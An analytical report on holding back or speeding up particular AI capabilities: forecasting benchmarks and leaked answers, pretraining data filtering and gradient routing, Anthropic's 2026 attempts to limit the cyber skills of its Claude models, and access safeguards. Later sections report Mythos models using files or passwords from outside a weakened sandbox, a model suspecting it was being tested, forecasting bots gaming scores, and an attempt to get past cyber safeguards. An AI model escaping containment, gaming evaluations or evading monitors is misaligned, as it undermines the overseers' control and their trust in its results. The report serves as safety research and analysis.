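Nobody seems to have tested how selective the forecasting scaffolds are. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't by themselves make it better at unrelated work. But thorough search and combining several attempts would help with many kinds of research, much as Medprompt raised scores in law as well as medicine. Calibration and calculating historical base rates are more specific to forecasting.

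### Leaked answers and distorted scores

Tests on old questions are reliable only to the extent that the answers are kept from the model. The training data may have covered the event, or a search tool may return an article with the wrong date. Telling a model to act as if it hadn't seen the answer doesn't work well. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models given this instruction and models that had not seen the answer.

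Some claims that AI had matched skilled human forecasters probably failed because answers had leaked into the tests. Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. Halawi informally found that the result didn't hold on other questions, and critics suspected that the system's searches had turned up leaked answers. The system's forecasts had also been adjusted with Platt scaling, while the crowd's had not. Without that adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Leaks would do more damage in training, where a model could be rewarded for finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

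Live questions prevent leaks, but developers can still find ways to raise a score without forecasting better. Metaculus noticed that some bots answered questions about whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft deliveries, with spikes of probability on the integers. This inflated their scores, and people could not easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format where the spikes don't help.

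ForecastBench's market questions can reward copying, because forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters and found that 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. Most would therefore have done better by repeating the price. A developer who wants a high rank can train a system to stay close to the price, but that training would be useless on questions that have no market.

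Imitating human forecasts can fail in live use too. Metaculus optimised one bot's prompt to bring its forecasts closer to those of the human Metaculus community. The new prompt did bring them closer, but in the Fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.8 points a question, against 4.7 for the original.

### Questions that are easy to score

A tournament needs questions that will resolve soon and without dispute, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what petrol will cost in April. But governments preparing for dangerous technologies need forecasts about events that are years away and have few precedents. The estimate about colds in 2040 can't be scored until then, so developers can't use it for reinforcement learning now. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term.

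Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, such as how a law would change the number of accidents if it passed. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and still considered the systems worse than top superforecasters. Conditional questions are hard to turn into training data because half of the forecast concerns a world that never comes about. If the law passes, nobody sees how many accidents there would have been without it.

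### Traders and governments

A system that forecasts elections and oil prices well is also useful for trading on them. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user would earn. FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 in about three months, which was more than the cup's $5,000 prize fund.

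Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Their money may speed up the development of better forecasting systems more than any prize could, leaving less for a charitable project to accelerate. It may also direct the work towards questions traders care about. A charity could probably add more by collecting data on long-term or conditional questions, where there is less trading profit to attract others.

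Governments are also customers. Mantic has worked for the British government, and Veselovsky worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A forecast of how a rival would respond to a blockade could lead one government to decide against it but help another plan it.

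## Removing training data to hold one capability back

A developer can leave out the training data that teaches one capability, to hold it back while others advance. The goal is a long negative lead time for that capability and no change for the others. Most of the research concerns knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, because a model without it can still do nearly everything people want.

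Filtering delays a capability only in the filtered model. If another company releases an equally good model trained on unfiltered data, anyone looking for the missing knowledge can use that one instead. Filtering can therefore delay a capability worldwide only if most leading developers do it.

### How a filter works

Pre-training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses two stages, the first of which is a keyword screen. To build the keyword list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. They compared how often each term appeared in those papers and in papers on general biology, and kept 6,178 terms for which the hazardous papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. The screen flags any document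 that contains at least two of these terms.

The screen also flags many harmless documents, such as articles about vaccines. In the second stage, a classifier (a small language model trained on labelled examples) gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, of which 1,500 are hazardous. The next table shows what three versions of the filter might do. The totals removed match the shares O'Brien and colleagues report for the last stage of their training data, and their keyword screen caught about 98% of hazardous documents in tests. The number of hazardous documents and the classifier's catch rates are invented.

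| Filter | Removed in total | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 9,360 | 30 | 7,890 |
| Keywords, then classifier with threshold 0.0105 | 4,960 | 60 | 3,520 |
| Keywords, then classifier with threshold 0.5 | 2,020 | 300 | 820 |

Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 keeps 2,700 more harmless documents in this example, but also 240 more hazardous ones. The better threshold depends on how much a model can learn from a few hundred hazardous documents and how much it loses without the harmless ones.

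### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific text and more question-and-answer examples. The researchers replaced the data they filtered out, so every model received the same amount of training. Even the most thorough two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute.

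The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. The questions test facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Many can be answered without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

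The table gives percentages of correct answers. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
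| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, they lost 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology. General scores hardly changed, and the small gains in two rows may be due to the documents that replaced the filtered ones.

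A filter might also lower the score by removing documents that look like exam questions, leaving the model with less training on the format. To check this, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on the same set of about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did in their study of test practice. Both models gained about 2 points on hazardous biology, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

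The filtered models also resisted relearning the material. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much text in absolute terms, less than a thousandth of the original training data. They expect the main obstacle for an outsider would be finding good material.

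A clearer limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore make up for much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find. This could also be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers, since it could give a vetted laboratory access to a database of sensitive papers while keeping it closed to everyone else.

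Removing text also worked better than adding false text. When the researchers trained models on papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors, the models' scores on hazardous knowledge often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to make better guesses.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They also describe this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing and lost 2.9 of them:

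(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Both figures are correct, but they leave different impressions because the filter removed a third of a fairly small advantage. On the same scale, the models in *Deep Ignorance* lost between 42% and 50% of their advantage when the questions included answer options. In Anthropic's experiment, scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The mathematics results were noisier, and an overly aggressive filter was most likely to harm performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

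The experiment also shows that it is hard to choose a good classifier in advance. Chen and colleagues first compared classifiers on test documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best. But when they used it as a second filtering stage on real pre-training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that the artificial documents were too different from real ones.

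Companies say little about how they filter the training data for their commercial models. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", for an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could do this kind of filtering but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. Public experiments are rare because a filter has to be in place when training begins, so testing one means paying to train a new model. The pre-training runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a compute contract worth $476,000.

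### Filtering single tokens

If an article about hydroponic farming includes one sentence on salmonella, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the relevant words. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

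Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that learn biology but not medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of the method, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version, which had the larger effect, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

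The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as poorly as the filtered one. For their largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute when medical tokens were removed, and about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The model trained without medical tokens scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

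A slowdown in compute can be converted into time if we assume a rate of progress:

delay in years = log(slowdown) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a 7,000-fold slowdown would delay the capability by almost four years, and a 30-fold slowdown would delay it by about 18 months. The growth rate is only an example, and the conversion assumes that the effect found in small models also holds in large ones. Rathi and Radford did find that both kinds of filter became more effective as their models grew.

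Removing a subject from a model's training data might also make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. But the model trained with a document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

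### Genome models without certain viruses

Genome models learn from DNA sequences in roughly the way language models learn from text. According to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), the developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Such a filter should be easier to build than one that has to detect dangerous text on web pages, because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

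It is harder to establish how much the omission weakened Evo 2. *ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark for viral genomics, includes a test of generating the protein-coding parts of viral genomes. The largest version of Evo 2 has match scores of 27.3% on short sequences and 26.2% on long ones. DNA has four letters, so if the score is the share of letters that match, random guessing would get about 25%. But the low scores may not be due to the omission, because reproducing a gene letter by letter is very difficult even for a model that has seen similar genes. Isolating the effect of the missing viruses would require training a second copy of Evo 2 with them included and comparing the two.

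Removing data on viruses would probably make the model less useful to some legitimate users, since people who design vaccines study many of the same viruses. Later training can restore some of what the developers left out, as it can with language models.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

A developer who wants one model with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public would normally have to train both from scratch. Gradient routing is meant to produce both from one training run.

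When a network learns from a piece of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make the text easier to predict. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes how to block parts of this signal depending on the text, so that different subjects are learned in different parts of the network. In simplified form, the update for each weight becomes:

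new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 if the weight may learn from that text and 0 if it may not. The original method could also block the signal partway through the network, which disturbed the updates to other weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which calculates the full gradient first and then discards the updates to weights that should not learn from the text. The table shows the results of using SGTM to try to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia.

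| Text | Removable part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | learns | helps to predict, but doesn't learn |
| Labelled as another subject | switched off | learns |
| Unlabelled | learns | learns |

After training, the researchers set the removable weights to zero. In each block of the 254-million-parameter model, these were the weights of one of the 32 attention heads (units that each run their own attention calculation) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feedforward layer.

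At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It was as resistant to relearning biology as the model trained with the stricter filter. However, it needed 5–6% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

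The method's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are incomplete. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A document filter would have missed all 144 million tokens, and the model would have learned from them as usual.

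This is probably because the removable part becomes good at Spanish early in training, so unlabelled Spanish text then mostly changes the weights already used for Spanish. Leakage into the rest of the network also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a separate module for each subject. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The versions they tested closely matched models trained on filtered data. The separation during training was incomplete, because in this experiment the rest of the network also learned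 from about half of the batches of specialised text.

When half the training data had no labels, the model with its modules removed predicted specialised text about as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With document filtering, the figure was 85%. These percentages are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical words from their medical test texts, whereas a virology paper also contains many ordinary words that any model can predict, which makes the effect look weaker.

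### An algorithm that acts selectively

Gradient routing changes how a network's weights are updated, so it changes the learning algorithm, and its effect is clearly selective. This seems to contradict the claim in the Forethought footnote that learning algorithms are typically too general to favour one application.

But like AlphaZero's algorithm, this one isn't specific to a single domain. It can remove virology, Spanish, biology or Lisp, depending on the labels on the training data. Once researchers publish such a method, anyone can use it to isolate any subject they can label. It also doesn't bring any capability forward, which is what the footnote is about.

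When every document was labelled, Roland and colleagues got similar results from a more conventional method. They trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each specialised subject. The data and labels were enough to make the effect selective without gradient routing. But with half the labels missing, the add-on method was no better than filtering at removing the specialised subjects, and GRAM was much better. The data and labels were the same, so the difference must have come from the training method.

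This is a narrow exception to a strict reading of the footnote. A learning algorithm that favours no subject can still matter for selective acceleration, because it can make a developer's choice of data more selective.

The evidence so far comes from small models. SGTM's largest had 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with up to 5 billion, about one seventy-fifth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, and trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The gap between keeping and removing a subject widened as the models got larger. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did useful work, and did not test whether the separation survives reinforcement learning or fine-tuning for instruction following. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any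 production model and may never do so.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well on scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents. A model that never sees the result of a particular experiment usually can't work it out from other texts. They contrast such facts with tendencies like writing toxic text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Models trained on data with the toxic text removed have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones.

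Removing training data is less likely to hold back a skill like planning or careful deduction, because a model can practise it on almost any subject. Some of these skills may still be easier to hold back than others. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *When Domains Interact*, leaving out the practice problems would have held logic back much more than mathematics.

The test with abstracts in the prompt is consistent with this distinction. Filtering kept the facts out of O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the models could still use a technical passage in the prompt to answer a question.

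The effect of model size also fits this explanation. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model gets better at virology papers mostly by learning how language works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model already knows most of that, so more of its remaining improvement has to come from facts found only in virology papers. If they are right, removing facts should become more effective as models grow, but this gives no reason to expect the same for skills that models can learn from ordinary text.

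Filters also tend to target facts. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they point out that text without medical knowledge can also improve a model's medical ability. A biochemistry textbook or a worked example in statistics might do this. Filtering out such material would also remove much of the data that makes the model useful for other work.

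None of these experiments tried to remove a general reasoning skill. Removing Lisp came closest, but Lisp has its own vocabulary and rules, and software can easily identify Lisp files. Finding a security flaw uses much of the same ability as finding an ordinary bug, so leaving specialised cyber training out of a commercial model may achieve little if its developer still trains it heavily on programming.

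## Cyber skills in the Claude models of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the cybersecurity skills of two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, by leaving cybersecurity tasks out of their training. It continued to improve their coding, which overlaps heavily with cybersecurity. The filtering experiments used small models and mostly removed facts, whereas Anthropic tried to limit a skill in some of the strongest models available. The published results compare different models rather than two versions of the same one, so they allow only a rough estimate of the effect.

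### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". The leap was especially large in cybersecurity. In one test, models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic later reported in the system card for Opus 4.8 that Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%.

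Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview in cyber skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the spillover is very large, and a developer could hardly improve a coding model without also making it better at attacking software.

There are reasons to doubt this account, though the evidence is only circumstantial. Exploits are well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether one works and old software has an almost endless supply of flaws to practise on. Anthropic had also been testing its models' cyber skills for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training tasks. When one skill improves much more than the others, targeted practice is often the cause, as it partly was in contest mathematics.

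OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed about as well as Mythos Preview in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to The Decoder, AISI sees this as part of a trend in which attack skills emerge as a by-product of better autonomy and programming. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with both companies having trained their models on cyber tasks.

### Training without cyber tasks

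Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. To know how well this worked, we would need the scores of an otherwise identical model trained without those efforts. The published scores do show that Opus 4.7 trailed Mythos Preview by more on some tests than on others. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, while the gap on the Firefox exploits was far wider.

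Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks. A model trained this way can still learn about security from pre-training text that filtering would remove, but it gets no deliberate practice at cyber tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, compares the two models with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than what the public can access.

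OSS-Fuzz gives the model one of about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. Any score above zero means the model found a flaw that crashes the program, and the top score means it exploited the flaw to take control of what the program does next.

In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives a collection of crashes that an earlier Claude model found, so it doesn't have to search for flaws itself. It has to turn one of the crashes into a working exploit. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual protections, and each model gets 250 trials. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws.

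ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 points for steps towards a working exploit. CyScenarioBench, built by the company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation in a simulated network, where each stage depends on the one before.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5:

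share closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | What the score counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | targets with any flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz | targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench | average points, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench | full exploits, of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
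| Firefox 147 | trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench | challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

(The average ExploitBench points come from runs in which the software urged the model to continue if it stopped early.)

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It attributes the gains since Opus 4.8 to general improvement. If this is right, leaving out the practice barely limited Opus 5's ability to find flaws and only partly limited its ability to exploit them.

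The overlap with ordinary debugging may explain the difference, since few programmers ever have to turn a crash into control over a program. A model trained only on ordinary work would have to build that skill from what it had read and its general problem-solving ability.

### How strong is the contrast?

The scores for finding flaws may understate the differences between the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model found flaws in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5, even though it was clearly better at exploitation. Three models of different strength all scored close to 80%, so Opus 5 may have matched Mythos 5 only because the test was saturated.

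Later results also suggest that the skill kept improving after the test had reached its limit. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with 1,829 previously published flaws, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. A Mozilla engineer says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox.

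The gap in exploitation may in turn look larger than it is. A full exploit requires a series of steps to work, and small differences at each step multiply. If an exploit takes *n* steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, then:

chance of a full exploit = *p*ⁿ

Suppose a Firefox exploit takes ten equally difficult steps. The scores in the table would imply a success rate per step of about 78% for Opus 4.8, 94% for Opus 5 and 99% for Mythos 5. A gap of only 5 points per step would thus put Opus 5 36 points behind Mythos 5 on full exploits. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 similarly earned 94% as many points as Mythos 5 but completed only 75% as many exploits.

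The OSS-Fuzz gap of 4 against 13 also rests on few successes. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20. The Firefox gap is much too large to be due to chance, although its 250 trials cover 50 types of crash and the model can choose which crash to develop, so they are not 250 separate problems.

The time limit also affects how the models compare. ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, allows each model either two or six hours per exploit. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours but fell behind with six. Mythos 5 may be better at using extra time on hard problems, whether or not they involve security.

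AISI found an even smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, as reported in the Opus 5 card. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On an industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed the attack. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they have gained access.

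These results are hard to reconcile with CyScenarioBench, where Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap. Differences between the tests might explain this. AISI's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so patience and organisation may matter more than inventing an exploit. They also have no active defenders, while CyScenarioBench includes monitoring that reacts to the intruder. But Anthropic used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges, so one or two unusual ones could change the average noticeably.

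### What else could explain the gap

Size may explain some of Opus 5's disadvantage. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests that it is smaller. Anthropic also found Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous biology research, although Opus 5 matched or slightly beat it on many shorter biology tests. The same weakness could affect both biology and exploitation. However, Opus 5 set new records in software engineering and professional work, so it isn't weaker at demanding tasks in general.

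A second problem is that Mythos 5 is a good comparison only if Anthropic trained it on cyber tasks, which the cyber section of the Opus 5 card doesn't establish. If the April leap was pure spillover, as in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, and the same holds for Mythos 5, then neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had targeted practice, and the lack of it can't explain why Opus 5 did worse. If Anthropic did train Mythos 5 on cyber tasks, leaving them out of Opus 5's training could explain much of the gap.

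Opus 5's results make the spillover account more believable. Anthropic says the model had no deliberate cyber training, yet it produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with two for Opus 4.8. Its average score was also slightly higher than Mythos Preview's, which came from an earlier round with fewer trials. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, general progress can evidently produce a large leap in exploitation too.

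That description is vague because Anthropic has not published a definition of a "cyber task". Finding the cause of a crash is routine debugging, but it is also the first stage of building an exploit. A company could leave out only exercises that reward attacks, or also code reviews that look for security holes. These choices could affect the model very differently.

Opus 5 could also have gained cyber skill indirectly. Its training data included synthetic data from other models, which could pass on some of those models' behaviors and methods. The data also ran to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the Firefox test, so it may have included descriptions of some of them. Either route would make the omission look less effective than it could be.

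Anthropic ran all the tests in the table. Outside groups designed ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench, which somewhat reduces the risk that those tests favor the company's argument. But the tests that show the contrast most clearly, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test, are Anthropic's own or were developed with Mozilla. AISI is the only independent tester here, and its results show the smallest difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models.

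A cleaner test would be to continue training one partly trained model with and without cyber tasks, then compare the two versions on cybersecurity and ordinary programming. Only Anthropic or another large developer could run it.

### How long the gap lasted

Release dates give a rough idea of the delay. Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7% of OSS-Fuzz targets in April, and Opus 5 passed that level three and a half months later, in July. On the Firefox exploits, Opus 5 still scored lower than Mythos Preview had in April.

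Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test included. The Opus models had therefore probably overtaken Mythos Preview at exploitation within five and a half months of its announcement. On these dates, they caught up with Mythos Preview at exploitation at most two months after they caught up at finding flaws, which is a short delay even if the omission caused all of it.

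The two months it took to close the gap may also be a poor guide to how long leaving out cyber tasks can hold back cyber skills, because the card's summary of the cyber results doesn't make clear whether Anthropic left them out of Opus 5.5's training as well. If it did, general progress made up for the missing practice; otherwise, the gap closed because Anthropic stopped trying to maintain it.

By October, the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them mattered less at Anthropic itself. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) reports that an internal model had combined flaws in widely used software into working exploits, and that vendors had fixed several of the flaws.

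### Limiting access instead

Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to Fable 5's rather than relying on the omission to make it safe to release. These safeguards limit which requests the model will fulfill without reducing its skill.

The safeguards work in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks like risky cyber work. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows searches for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

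Safeguards have a much larger effect than anything visible in the training comparison. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym without safeguards and 1.0% with them. On the Firefox test, its share of trials with at least partial success fell from 68.8% to zero with safeguards.

The same model can also have different limits for different users. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten CyScenarioBench challenges under three levels of access.

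| Access | Trials completed, of 50 |
|---|---|
| General public | 0 |
| Verified defenders | 4 |
| Verified teams that test security by simulating attacks | 34 |

The model had the same skill in all three rows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share identical weights. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, most products pass it to Opus 4.8, so Fable performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A model trained without cyber tasks remains useful after newer models overtake it, because the company can use it to give some help with sensitive requests instead of using its strongest model.

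Vetted access gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. If Anthropic had been able to remove cyber skills from every model, doing so would have removed this benefit along with the danger.

The restrictions have also spread to cheaper models. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in its mid-priced series to have these restrictions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% of a set of multi-stage cyber challenges with its safeguards off, against 3.3% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Haiku has somewhat lighter restrictions, which makes sense if safeguards are meant to match skill.

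Access limits can fail in ways that a missing skill would not. A user may find a way around the detectors, although this seems difficult. One outside firm spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's safeguards and completed a single task, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's detectors. A model that lacked the skill would be less useful to the thief, at least until someone trained it in that skill. Competitors can also train models on Claude's answers, which Anthropic says they do on an industrial scale.

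Detectors aimed at users also do little about a model that uses its cyber skills on its own initiative. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was the most skilled of the three, so the decline must reflect a change in what the models tend to do. The decline may be less reassuring than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested.

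### Holding back AI research skills

Anthropic has since tried to limit another set of skills during training. Help Net Security reports that the company held back Mythos 5.2's gains in work that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language-model architectures and writing faster low-level programs for AI chips. Anthropic says the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these areas and that the limits did not affect related skills, including coding as an agent.

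If independent tests confirm this, it will be better evidence of selective control than the cyber results, because the company will have separated two kinds of programming within one model. Keeping Mythos 5.2 level with Opus 5.5, which came out about seven weeks earlier, has so far held those skills back by only that long.

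## The debate over developing protective AI first

Anthropic held back Mythos 5.2's AI research skills while its other skills advanced, to influence the order in which capabilities arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed doing this with technology in general. He defined "differential technological development" as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", and gave priority to technologies that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

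Bostrom doubted that governments could completely ban anything with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for microscopic robots that copy themselves, because a single breach could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and therefore sometimes over which comes first. In biology, for example, he wanted research on vaccines, drugs and sensors to outpace research on weapons.

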